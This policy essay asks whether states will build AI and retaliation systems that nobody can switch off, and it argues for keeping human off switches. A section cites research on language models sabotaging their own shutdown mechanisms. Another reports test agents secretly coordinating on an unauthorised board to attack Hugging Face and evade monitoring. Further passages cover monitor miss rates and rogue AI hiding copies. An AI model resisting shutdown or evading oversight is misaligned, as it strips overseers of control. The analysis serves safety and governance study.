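Russia has accepted in its papers for these talks that an autonomous weapon's control system should allow intervention, including partial or complete deactivation. But it would let either a human operator or a higher-level control system intervene, so another machine could control the off switch. It also wants each state to choose its own forms of human control. Russia could probably defend almost any version of Perimeter on these terms.

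Xi repeated the general principle when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, calling on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which cites the state news agency Xinhua. China had declined to vote for the UN resolution a year earlier, so it seems more willing to state the principle than to accept an outside demand.

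### The American-Chinese incident channel

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but they have not agreed to keep an off switch on their AI systems. Their first official AI talks, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. The Los Angeles Times reports that the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and wanted to discuss export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Beijing naturally sees an American proposal to limit a technology as "a trap". The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments in 2026.

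In September, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that Washington calls the technology "super intelligence". In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments also expected to exchange best practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). The governments had promised another session that month, but no public report seems to confirm that it took place.

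The United States and China have not published a definition of an incident for their planned AI incident channel or named who will answer the calls. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says each government would first need its own AI companies to report serious incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

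In that case, the government responsible would want to persuade the other that it had not ordered the attack. The other government would naturally tell it to switch the system off. It could prove its good faith within minutes by doing so, but without a working off switch it could only describe the system and advise the victim on how to defend itself. The channel therefore gives states some reason to keep control, even though the agreement does not require it.

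### What the rules leave out

| Rule | What it covers | Legal force | Who is outside it | Does it require a working stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | American autonomous weapons, except cyber | Internal order | Other states | Partly |
| Senate draft | American autonomous weapons and military AI | None yet | Other states | Yes |
| Political Declaration | Military AI | Not binding | China and Russia, among others | No, only an example |
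| Biden–Xi statement | Decision to use nuclear weapons | Political promise | Other nuclear states | No |
| UN resolution 80/23 | Nuclear command systems | Not binding | No nuclear weapons state voted for it | Not explicitly |
| US–China channel | AI "incidents", not yet defined | Political agreement | Other states | No |

Most of these rules don't restrict automated cyber retaliation. Directive 3000.09 excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", and the nuclear promises don't apply to it. The Political Declaration is broad enough to include a military cyber system but imposes no duty. The Senate draft might cover one too, depending on its final definitions.

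The general law of war applies to cyberattacks that cause enough damage. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those responsible to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. This is the closest any widely accepted treaty comes to a duty to stop. But the United States isn't a party to the protocol. Armies have also long used shells and missiles that nobody can call back, so a lawyer could reasonably argue that the duty applies only while stopping is still possible.

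The gap is wider for data centres. A hardened computing site is not a weapon, so Directive 3000.09 excludes it, and a civilian ministry's site would also fall outside the Political Declaration. If the government with the four cyber-defence sites made them impossible to switch off, it would probably break none of the rules in the table.

### In a war that a state is losing

The international promises would do little to restrain a government that feared destruction, because it would have far more at stake than its reputation and no inspector could show that it had broken them. The American directive would be only slightly stronger, since one official can waive the review and the Pentagon can change the rest.

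A law like the Senate draft would be more binding, because changing it would take a vote in Congress, and officers and contractors might refuse to break it. Its main effect, however, would come years before a war, when the system would have to be built. A state can't easily connect sensors, decision software and weapons in the last week of a conflict, so a rule that prevents it from doing so in peacetime also restrains it later. A rule that only forbids switching on an existing system is much weaker, and would have let the Soviet Union build the automatic mode that Belyakov wanted.

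Leaders' own interests would still restrain some governments. A leader who hopes to negotiate needs to be able to stop the fighting, especially as his position gets worse. But a ruler who expects to be killed if he loses gains little from control he won't live to use. His officers also have more reason to abandon him as defeat approaches, so an AI system looks more reliable by comparison. He would probably give up the off switch if a suitable system already existed, but he would have less reason to trust one his engineers had just built, because it might malfunction while he was still alive.

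## What could go wrong if a hardened system malfunctioned or pursued its own aims?

Protections that stop an enemy from disabling a system can also stop its owner from shutting it down after an error. The owner might need to do so because the system has mistaken a harmless event for an attack, because it is exchanging attacks with another country's system in a conflict neither government chose, or because the AI running it is pursuing a goal nobody gave it. False alarms and runaway exchanges between machines have a long history, but the evidence on AI with its own aims is newer and more disputed.

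### The alarm of September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and a few minutes later that it had launched several. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the satellites' command centre. His crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. But the visual picture from the satellites did not confirm a launch, and Petrov reported the alarm as false.

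Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, gives Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm. Petrov thought a sudden attack was unlikely even in a tense year, and he expected a real one to involve far more missiles. He also knew that false alarms happened and that the satellite system, in service for only nine months, was still unproven.

An investigation blamed software that mishandled difficult lighting. In a later analysis on armscontrol.ru, Forden, Podvig and Postol suggested that the sun had lined up with the American missile fields and a satellite near the autumn equinox, and that clouds had reflected sunlight like mirrors. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep out background sunlight, but this didn't work that night.

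A machine in Petrov's place would have launched if it needed only a satellite warning, because the software had already classified the signal as a missile attack. Under Perimeter's conditions, it would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and there were none. On his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), Podvig argues that the popular story that Petrov saved the world assumes the Soviet Union would launch on warning, when it actually planned to absorb an attack and then retaliate. He thinks Petrov's superiors would probably have recognised the alarm as false anyway. At most, they were likely to issue the preliminary command, which makes a launch order possible without giving one.

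The case therefore supports a human veto less than people often suppose, and gives more support to waiting until something has exploded before retaliating. Automated cyber retaliation can't easily follow that rule, because there is no equally clear proof of a cyberattack.

Podvig also argues that if an officer in a bunker turns a key whenever a red light comes on, it may not matter much if the key turned automatically instead. This complicates the five-degree scale, because a degree 4 system whose officer never refuses is in effect at degree 5. He worries more about the automation that assesses early warning, which is already in place in both Russia and the United States.

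### An order that most commanders ignored

In the 1970s, a technical malfunction sent a mistaken order to about thirty Soviet command centres. Most commanders ignored it, and nobody came close to firing. Podvig explains that it was an order to raise readiness, which commanders would expect in a crisis, not the later command that enables a launch.

Software would probably have carried out the order at all thirty centres. Checking that the order was genuine might not have helped, since it came from the army's own equipment. The commanders seem to have asked instead whether the order made sense that day.

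Soviet operators had practice in doubting their warning systems, which they widely regarded as unreliable, and they read ambiguous signals accordingly. Officers using a better system would get less practice. Suppose a poor sensor raises ten false alarms a year, and its officers, who are used to them, catch 99.9%. On average, one gets through every hundred years. Now suppose a much better sensor raises one false alarm every twenty years, but the officer on duty has never seen one and has only an even chance of catching it. One then gets through every forty years on average. The crew of the Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado had similarly been trained to trust their system.

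### False data, by accident and on purpose

Training exercises have also set off real missile alarms. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a Soviet radar site in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode during a demonstration for a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China. The alarm reached the General Staff, and an army command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the missiles would have landed.

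A similar false alarm occurred in the United States on 9 November 1979. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* calls it the training tape incident and describes how computers at three command posts showed a massive Soviet strike. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. After six minutes, satellites had still not confirmed any missiles, and leaders decided against retaliation. A system with no off switch that acted within five minutes would have retaliated before they made that decision.

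Equipment failures can have the same effect. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), describing American false alarms in June 1980, reports that NORAD, the North American air defence command, said such events happened "two or three times a year". If each had set off an automatic response, the rate would have been about a thousand times the limit in the earlier worked example. An automated system would need further checks that caught nearly all such false alarms.

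In 1978 and 1979 the computers accepted false data because it reached them through the usual channels in the usual form. A third country that wanted two rivals to fight could try to supply such data. Getting inside a nuclear warning network would be very hard, but a real attack routed through one rival's computers might set off the other's cyber retaliation system.

People who face a forged attack can ask who benefits from it and wait for more evidence. A machine checks whether its conditions are met, so a forger who learns those conditions knows exactly how much to fake. Even if the government discovers the forgery within the hour, it can't act on that knowledge unless it can still stop the system. The forger also runs less risk than before. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, lists the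 loss of confident attribution among the ways AI may undermine deterrence.

### When two machines answer each other

On 6 May 2010 the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Trading volume rose to almost eight times its level at the same time the day before, as automated programs bought and sold at high speed. Hammond and colleagues use this "flash crash" to illustrate a feedback loop, in which each program's trades change the prices that the others react to. Later research found that the high-speed programs, which had seemed harmless in calm conditions, did not cause the crash but made it worse by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market.

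A safeguard outside the programs helped end the crash when an exchange halted trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. Prices then began to recover. Two states in conflict have no similar outside authority that can pause both sides.

A small measurement error can make such a loop escalate. In a hypothetical example, two countries each have a system that answers a cyberattack by inflicting 90% of the damage it estimates it has suffered. If the estimates are accurate and an accident causes one unit of damage, each reply is smaller than the last, and the total comes to ten units even if nobody intervenes. If each system overestimates the damage by a third, every reply is 20% larger than the last, and the thirtieth does about 237 units of damage. At ten seconds a reply, that takes five minutes. The rule looked restrained when both governments approved it, but it depended on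 measuring damage accurately, which even human teams find difficult.

Most of such an exchange would probably take longer than ten seconds. Each side could launch the attacks it had prepared within seconds, but once it had used them up it would have to find new ways in, which could take hours or days. That might give the governments time to intervene. Only one of them would need a working off switch, because if either system stopped, the other would soon have no attacks to respond to.

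Hammond and colleagues also warn that many systems may come to depend on a few models. Similar programs can react to the same signal at the same moment, so two rivals using the same open model might misread an event in the same way.

Their case study on automated deterrence pairs Perimeter with the shooting down of the Tornado. They conclude that an inflexible commitment may help a state in the short term but risks uncontrolled escalation. The examples fit this conclusion only loosely, because neither involves two machines facing each other, and the description of Perimeter as automatic and largely irrevocable conflicts with the evidence that officers had to give the order. Their warning about a race to commit is stronger. If each state rushes to commit first, they may make commitments that can't both be kept, like Kahn's conflicting criminal codes.

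### Models that interfere with their own shutdown

If a shutdown would prevent an AI system from finishing its task, avoiding the shutdown can become part of doing the task. This can happen even if the system doesn't fear being switched off.

The best-known evidence comes from Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at the non-profit Palisade Research. In 2025 they reported that several leading models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to complete a simple task. Some did so even when explicitly told not to interfere with it, and in the most extreme case the sabotage rate reached 97%.

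Researchers disagree about what this means. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. When they made clear that shutdown came first, the models they tested stopped resisting. Schlatter and colleagues also found that the wording of the instructions made a large difference, which fits this explanation, but they still saw some resistance when the instructions were clear. These models are all more than a year old, and the results may not hold for their successors.

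A hardened system could do harm through confusion alone, because its instructions would make it easy to mistake a real stop order for a false one. The government with the four cyber-defence sites wants its AI to keep hospital networks running through an attack, reject false stop orders and obey real ones. But during an attack, a real order may arrive late, damaged or from an unfamiliar official. If the AI itself judges whether the order is real, the government's ability to switch it off depends on that judgement. The generators, spare copies and alternative routes would also already be in place, so the AI would need much less skill to stay running than a model that had to arrange them itself.

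### How long it took to notice the Hugging Face attack

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how long a capable operator can take to notice that something is wrong. OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of a large group of agents that it believed were isolated from one another. The research organisation METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

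The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Even with a very good off switch, OpenAI could hardly have stopped the attack in time, because it did not know there was anything to stop.

OpenAI has since changed its monitoring and, according to Axios, says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may well be true, but OpenAI designed the system after the incident, so one would expect it to catch at least that attack. Anthropic's results are less reassuring. Of 40 simulated attacks, its monitors missed 20 in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten.

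These companies had strong reason to monitor their agents closely and could read much of what the agents wrote. A defence ministry whose sites are cut off in a war would see less. If it took nine days to notice a problem, taking another hour to find a way to stop the system would hardly matter. But if better monitoring gave it a day's warning, the warning would be useful only if the ministry could switch the system off.

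### What hardening takes away from an emergency response

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts emergency measures into three classes by how disruptive they are. Their targets include the data centres, networks and power that an AI system needs to continue running. Hardening is meant to keep that same infrastructure working.

| Class of response | Typical measures | What a hardened system might do |
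|---|---|---|
| 0: up to one facility | Automatic kill switch, isolating the system | Move its work to another site |
| 1: parts of the infrastructure | Shutting down groups of data centres, disconnecting networks | Run on without a link, or from a site the authorities can't reach |
| 2: essential services | Shutting down electricity and production | Run on its own generators while hospitals lose power |

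Gruetzemacher argues that officials should use a class of measures only when the harm they face is at least roughly as large as the harm the measures would do. Hardening makes this proportion difficult to keep, because if the mild measures no longer work, officials have to choose between doing nothing and doing something far more destructive. The most destructive measures, such as cutting power, may harm the public long before they affect the AI.

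His framework also has automatic circuit-breakers for accidents, such as two systems caught in a loop. They work like a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown. A breaker that fails should disconnect the AI, whereas a hardened system might keep running.

After stopping the system, officials also have to find and remove any dormant copies before they restore power and networks, or the emergency may begin again. Gruetzemacher considers an AI clever enough to hide pieces of itself on people's devices. A hardened system could come back without being that clever, because its designers would have given it spare copies and software to start them.

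More drastic ways to stop a rogue system look no better. A study by Michael Vermeer of RAND, summarised by Gruetzemacher, considers shutting down the global internet, releasing other AI programs to hunt the rogue one or compete with it for computing power, and detonating a nuclear weapon at high altitude so that its electromagnetic pulse disables electronics. Vermeer found that a complete internet shutdown would be particularly difficult, and Gruetzemacher adds that a hunting program would probably need as much freedom as the AI it was hunting. Military sites are often shielded against electromagnetic pulses, so a hardened system might survive one that destroyed the civilian electronics around it.

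If the system can also retaliate, trying to shut it down may trigger retaliation. It could classify cut network links, disabled data centres or a nuclear explosion overhead as the kind of attack it was designed to answer. A foreign government would face the greatest risk, since it has no authority over the system and could act only by attacking it. Threatening the state that owns the system would achieve little if that state could not stop it either. Generous and colleagues note that a rogue AI might also be impossible to deter.

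Hardened systems would also complicate plans for an international halt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI's technical governance team, proposes that countries build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI. Countries could later use it to halt work on the most advanced systems until researchers were confident it was safe to resume. MIRI thinks AI far more capable than people would probably cause human extinction. Many researchers disagree, but even a government that thinks the danger is small might want to be able to halt AI development.

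Much of the agenda concerns controlling specialised chips, which requires governments to know where the chips are. A state with a secret, self-powered data centre would have to reveal it to inspectors or demand an exemption, which its rivals would then want too. The data centre could therefore obstruct an agreement even if it never malfunctioned.

### A machine too simple to have aims

A state could reply that its system will be nothing like the models that sabotage their own shutdown. It might be a narrow program that follows a few hundred written rules, all of which engineers could read. Such a program, like Perimeter's command rockets, can't form a plan, deceive its operators or decide to copy itself.

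A state that insists on hardening something would be much safer hardening a simple program than a capable agent, because a simple program has no aims of its own. But programs without aims can still go wrong, as the computers that falsely showed a Soviet attack in 1979 and the trading programs in the 2010 flash crash did. A simple program may also be easier for a third party to trigger deliberately, because it responds the same way every time.

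A state may also find that a simple program can't carry out lasting cyber retaliation, which requires the kind of AI the state was trying to avoid.

Data centres pose a slower problem, because bunkers and generators last for decades while AI companies replace their leading models within months. A ministry could harden a site for a simple program and a few years later install a general-purpose agent there, without anyone asking again who can switch it off.

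## Can a state get the same protection and keep the off switch?

A state can mostly get the same resilience and keep the off switch, because it can protect its weapons, its chain of command and its AI systems against attack without giving up the power to stop them. Whether it can get the same deterrence depends on why the rival doubts it would retaliate. If the rival thinks nobody will be left to order retaliation, the state can fix that and keep its off switch. If the rival thinks the leaders will choose not to retaliate, no substitute works as directly as removing the choice.

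### Weapons that survive the first strike

An attack can prevent retaliation by destroying a country's weapons or killing the people who could order their use. Submarines at sea and missiles on trucks are hard to find, so some would probably survive. They also give the government time to find out what happened and who is now in charge.

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that a state confident its nuclear forces would survive an attack has little to gain from automation and may not think it worth the risk of accidents. A state that fears losing its forces may accept that risk. The theory is plausible, but Perimeter fits it imperfectly. The Soviet Union already had missile submarines when it built Perimeter, and its planners still worried that no order would reach the crews. Survivable weapons reduce the need for a dead hand, but a state without one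 also needs someone to survive and give the launch order.

Many states also can't acquire them. Missile submarines take decades to develop, and Britain needs four to keep one at sea. A small arsenal on land is more likely to be wiped out in an attack than a large one. Suppose each missile has a 10% chance of surviving, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is 98.5% for a state with 40 missiles, but only 65% for a state with ten.

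AI could make this worse. Horowitz and colleagues think machine learning could help find mobile missiles and submarines, though a disarming attack would require tracking them in real time. If better tracking cut each missile's chance of survival to 2%, even the state with 40 missiles would have only a 55% chance of keeping at least one. It might respond by putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft that can stay hidden for longer, but hackers could interfere with these craft, or it could lose control of them.

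A country without nuclear weapons might rely on an ally instead, but allies have the same credibility problem. Schwartz and Horowitz give the example of Charles de Gaulle, who doubted that the United States would "trade New York for Paris". The small powers that might want a cyber dead hand therefore have the fewest alternatives.

### Five people who can give the order

A state can also make sure someone survives to decide. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated nuclear launch authority in various circumstances, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. The difficulty is choosing how many people must agree.

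Suppose a single leader has a 60% chance of surviving an attack. The state instead gives keys to five people in different places, each with an independent 60% chance of surviving. Suppose each also has a 1% chance of wrongly trying to launch in peacetime, because of a false alarm or for reasons of their own.

| Who must act | Enough people survive | Enough people try to launch wrongly |
|---|---|---|
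| A single leader | 60% | 1% |
| Any one of five | 99% | 4.9% |
| Any two of five | 91% | 0.1% |
| Any three of five | 68% | 0.001% |

Requiring three of the five is very safe but survives an attack only slightly more often than a single leader does. Letting any one of them act almost guarantees that someone can retaliate, but it also lets one person start a war alone. Requiring two is a good compromise. Adding people also helps, since requiring any three of nine works 97% of the time.

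These figures depend on keeping the keyholders apart. If all five are in one building, where a single bomb would kill them all, the chance that enough survive falls back to 60% under every rule. The survivors also have to find one another, which may be hard when the phones are not working and nobody knows who is alive.

The same five people could hold the keys for stopping an AI system. If any one of them can stop it, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them will be left to do so. But an enemy then needs only one key, and with a 10% chance of stealing each, the enemy has a 41% chance of getting one. If stopping the system takes two keys, the enemy's chance falls to 8%, and the owner still has a 91% chance of being able to stop it.

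This arrangement appeals least to a ruler who fears a coup. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that such a ruler might automate his nuclear forces so that a few trusted people can control them. North Korea seems to prefer concentrated authority. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) reports that the revised constitution strengthens Kim Jong Un's authority over nuclear forces. *North Korea amends law to launch Nukes if Leader attacked* (ARY News, 2026) connects the country's latest rules on automatic retaliation with the attacks on Iran's leaders.

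### Stop orders that only the owner can give

The four cyber-defence sites use digital signatures. The owner signs each order with a private key, and each site checks the signature with a matching public key, which cannot produce signatures. An enemy who captures a site therefore finds nothing that would help forge an order. The enemy could still record a genuine stop order during an exercise and send it again during a war. To prevent this, the site can send the owner a new random number each time and accept only a signed order that includes it.

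Nuclear weapons use a different method, a built-in lock called a permissive action link that prevents the weapon from working until someone enters the right code. The United States developed these locks in the early 1960s, when it had nuclear weapons on allied aircraft in Europe and very little to stop a foreign pilot from taking off with one. American commanders resisted the locks at first. They came to accept them partly because, in a crisis, they could spread locked weapons over many bases, which made the weapons harder to destroy, and still control their use.

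A lock offers almost no protection if its owner uses a code that everyone knows. The analyst Bruce Blair claimed that the launch code for American land-based missiles was once set to eight zeros. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objected that Blair had confused permissive action links with separate "use control systems", though such a code would be a weakness in either device.

A permissive action link controls whether a weapon can be used, but it can't recall a missile in flight. An AI system could have a similar lock on its most dangerous functions. The government with the four cyber-defence sites could encrypt any tools for attacking another country, so the sites could block intruders without permission but would need a code to retaliate.

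Authority that lapses unless the owner renews it can also stop a system that is already running. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building this into AI chips. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits that control essential operations, and each circuit would work roughly as follows:

1. When the chip is turned on, the circuit has an allowance of zero and blocks the operation it controls.
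2. It generates a random number, which the chip's operator sends to whoever has the authority to license the chip.
3. That authority signs a licence for this number. The circuit checks the signature and adds to its allowance.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When none is left, the circuit blocks the operation again.

To run the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of these circuits without damaging the chip. Petrie estimates that 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of the area of a leading AI chip. He chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip that is offline and in an unknown place. The owner of a hardened data centre could face much the same problem.

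Petrie calls his design a "deadman's switch". A chip with this switch stops unless someone tells it to continue. Despite the similar name, this is the opposite of a dead hand, which acts unless someone tells it not to.

| Method | No messages get through | An enemy steals the key | Every copy of the key is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed stop order | The system keeps running | The enemy can stop it | Nobody can stop it with an order |
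| Lock on a weapon | The weapon stays locked unless someone on site has the code | The enemy can use the weapon if he also captures it | Nobody can use it |
| Lapsing authority | The system stops when its licence runs out | The enemy can keep it running | It stops for good |
| Dead hand with a cancel code | It may retaliate | The enemy can cancel the retaliation | Nobody can cancel the retaliation |

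Authority that lapses unless renewed suits a state that fears an enemy will steal its keys and switch the system off, because a stolen key can only renew the licence. But mutinous officers, or a model that resists shutdown, could use a stolen key to keep the system running. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to sign each licence and using different keys for different batches of chips. In case the keys are lost, the owner would store encrypted copies in several places.

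The main difficulty is deciding how long a licence should last. If it lasts 14 days, an enemy must block every renewal for up to 14 days to stop the system. But if the owner's stop orders can't get through either, the owner may also have to wait 14 days. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a related design in which a chip could store several licences in advance. This would keep a cut-off site running longer but also lengthen the owner's wait.

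A state could reduce this conflict by giving different functions permissions that last for different periods. The four sites might have permission to block intruders for 30 days at a time but to attack for only an hour. If they lost contact, they could keep protecting hospitals for up to a month, but their authority to attack would end within an hour. A chip could also keep running at reduced capacity after its licence expired, an option described in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025).

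These methods protect a defensive system well. They are less useful for retaliation after a decapitation strike, because an enemy could kill the leaders and wait until the authority to attack expires. The state could partly solve this by letting any two of the five keyholders renew the authority. Retaliation would then be possible 91% of the time, and the authority would expire if the survivors stopped renewing it.

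### Triggers that disable a state's own assets

A permissive action link can stop a rogue officer from using a weapon, but it does not restrain the government that holds the code. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how a government might restrain itself. Patell and Guest worry that rivals might attack the United States to keep it from developing AI powerful enough to threaten their survival. The United States could make such an attack less likely by convincing rivals that it would not use its AI to threaten their survival.

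One of their more speculative ideas is "automatic degradation". If credible evidence indicated that the United States had launched a first strike, a mechanism would lock or damage valuable American assets, such as AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure. For example, it might cut the power to important military data centres. Unlike a dead hand, which retaliates against a rival's attack, this mechanism would penalise its own state for striking first.

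Patell and Guest compare automatic degradation to the UN sanctions on Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal. Once a party to the deal reported a serious breach, the sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Patell and Guest are unsure whether automatic degradation should have a similar way to cancel the punishment. A powerful state might use it to escape punishment, but without it a false alarm could be disastrous.

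By faking an American first strike, a rival could trigger automatic degradation and shut down American data centres without firing a missile at them. Patell and Guest compare this with deceiving an "active shield", a weapon that can fire only after an enemy attacks. An enemy can keep an active shield locked by hiding its attack, and jamming may be enough, whereas triggering automatic degradation requires false evidence of an American attack. Creating that evidence may be harder if the enemy must forge an authenticated message. But if the trigger relies on radar or seismic sensors, faking a signal may be easier than hiding a real one.

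The United States could cheat too, by building new systems that the mechanism did not cover. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such a loss of sovereignty today, and are not sure that it should. A state that hardens its AI so that enemies can't switch it off would have even less reason to accept the mechanism, because it would give those enemies a new way to switch the AI off.

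Simpler restrictions are harder to exploit. Patell and Guest suggest geofencing, which disables a weapon outside a permitted area. The weapon only has to determine where it is, not who attacked whom. Geofencing could make an accident less harmful, though an enemy who can interfere with navigation might still be able to disable the weapon.

### When the rival doubts the leader's will

A threat of retaliation works only if someone with authority survives and then chooses to retaliate. In the earlier example, the rival attacks if the chance of retaliation is below 0.4. Suppose the leader has a 0.6 chance of surviving and, if alive, a 0.6 chance of retaliating. The overall chance is then 0.36, so the rival attacks. The state can fix this without a machine by letting any two of five keyholders order retaliation. If a surviving pair is as willing as the leader, the chance rises to about 0.55 and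 the rival holds back.

But if the leader and keyholders would retaliate only 20% of the time, the chance of retaliation can't rise above 20%, even if all of them are certain to survive. More submarines, keyholders and backup links would not help, because the rival already believes the state can retaliate and doubts only that it will.

A state could give the decision to people who are more willing to fight. Schwartz and Horowitz explain that delegating authority to officers can make a nuclear threat more believable, partly because an officer might act without permission. This achieves some of the effect of automation, but most governments try hard to prevent unauthorized action. The state could also penalize a leader for using the off switch, through loss of office or of something else the leader values. But after a nuclear attack, few penalties would matter much to a leader trying to save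 what was left of the country.

The substitutes therefore work least well for states whose threats a cautious leader would probably not carry out. Schwartz and Horowitz expect stronger retaliatory forces to reduce the incentive to automate "at least for defensive purposes". A state that wants to seize territory, or that is losing a conventional war, might still see an advantage in automation, though Schwartz and Horowitz's surveys suggest it is modest. Any advantage depends on the rival believing that nobody can call off the retaliation, and the rival won't believe that if it knows there is an off switch.

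## Which states might do this, and how likely is it?

Few governments are likely to deliberately build a retaliation system that nobody can stop. North Korea and Russia have some of the strongest reasons to consider one, but nobody has confirmed that either has a machine that would fire without an officer's decision. Governments are much more likely to find that some of their data centres, drones and defensive software are hard to stop in a war, because they hardened them one step at a time and never checked the combined effect.

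### How plausible is each degree?

The ratings in this table are the author's judgements. "Documented" means public evidence shows a real case, even if it predates modern AI. "Possible under pressure" means a government might do it if it feared destruction, but probably not otherwise.

| Degree | Cyber retaliation | Computing infrastructure | Military command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Enemies can't stop it, but the owner can | Likely within a few years: AI can carry out long attacks, but no deployed system is publicly known | Documented: data centres already operate in old mines and bunkers | Documented: automated missile warnings go to officers who can still hold fire |
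| 2. The supplier can't stop it either | Likely within a few years: states can run open models on their own machines | Documented: France's armed forces ministry has an agreement to run Mistral's models on French-controlled computers | Documented: Anthropic can't shut down the Pentagon's Claude |
| 3. It runs on without contact | Possible under pressure: hidden programs could act when messages stop, but a broken cable might set them off | Likely within a few years: backup power and failover are common, and both can undo the owner's own shutdown | Documented: some drones in Ukraine can attack after jamming |
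| 4. It acts after the leaders are lost, but a person can veto | Possible under pressure: it is cheaper than a nuclear force, but may blame the wrong country | Possible under pressure: a besieged government might give its sites preset orders, though few services need them | Documented: Perimeter, which needs an officer's order |
| 5. Nobody can stop it once armed | Improbable: access expires, and leaders want to be able to end a long campaign | Improbable: it adds little protection, and soldiers can eventually reach a known building | Possible under pressure: Russia may have the equipment, and a ruler facing defeat might switch it on |

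The cyber ratings depend mainly on whether AI becomes able to identify attackers reliably and keep its access to a rival's networks. If it could do both, degrees 3 and 4 would become likely, because AI can already carry out much of an attack. The infrastructure ratings depend on whether governments build the sites they have announced and whether they keep control of the generators and failover software.

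The rating for degree 5 in military command is the most doubtful, since it rests largely on Khalin's claim that Russia can retaliate automatically. If he only meant an improved Perimeter, a ruler would first have to build the rest of the system, and "improbable" would be a fairer rating. The rating also excludes devices that meet the definition only briefly or narrowly, such as a jammed drone or the detonation system on early B-52 bombers.

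An unstoppable nuclear system seems more plausible than an unstoppable cyber one, even though it would do far more harm, because missiles remain usable for years while access to a rival's networks is lost sooner.

### What makes a government more likely to try

Schwartz and Horowitz write that a leader might automate nuclear use if he fears that a stronger nuclear power will kill him, if he fears that AI has made conventional war so fast that he could lose before he can react, or if he is already losing.

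The killing of Iran's supreme leader in 2026 made the fear of decapitation strikes more concrete. Andrei Lankov, a North Korea specialist at Kookmin University in Seoul, called the killing a wake-up call for Pyongyang, according to Lidovky.cz's *Pokud Kima zabijí, udeříme jadernými zbraněmi, hrozí KLDR*. Analysts in the article think a similar operation would be much harder in North Korea, because the country is almost closed to outsiders and Kim Jong Un travels by armoured train with a large guard.

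News reports in May that North Korea's revised constitution required an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy killed Kim should be treated with caution. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : comment l'assassinat de Khamenei a poussé Kim Jong-un dans ses retranchements* (2026) repeats the claim, but attributes the wording it quotes to the country's nuclear policy law, which already said much the same in 2022. The reports relied on a South Korean intelligence briefing because, as Cole reports, Pyongyang did not put the constitution back online until November. The intelligence service did not say whether any automatic trigger existed. Lankov commented that an officer responsible for retaliating would now feel legally bound to do so, which assumes that an officer is still involved in the decision.

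A government that doubts that its weapons would survive an attack also has more reason to take risks. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, suggests that automation might tempt North Korea "or even Pakistan" more than other nuclear states, because both see themselves as highly vulnerable. He doesn't predict that either will adopt it.

He also links Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers to its sense of being weaker than the United States in conventional forces. An article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, describes Russia as the only state so far to express willingness to deploy a fully autonomous nuclear-armed system. Poseidon, a nuclear-armed Russian underwater drone, could in theory wait near an enemy's coast for years, and it might be hard to recall because reliable communication is difficult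 underwater. But Horowitz notes that people dispute how close Poseidon is to deployment, and even whether it exists.

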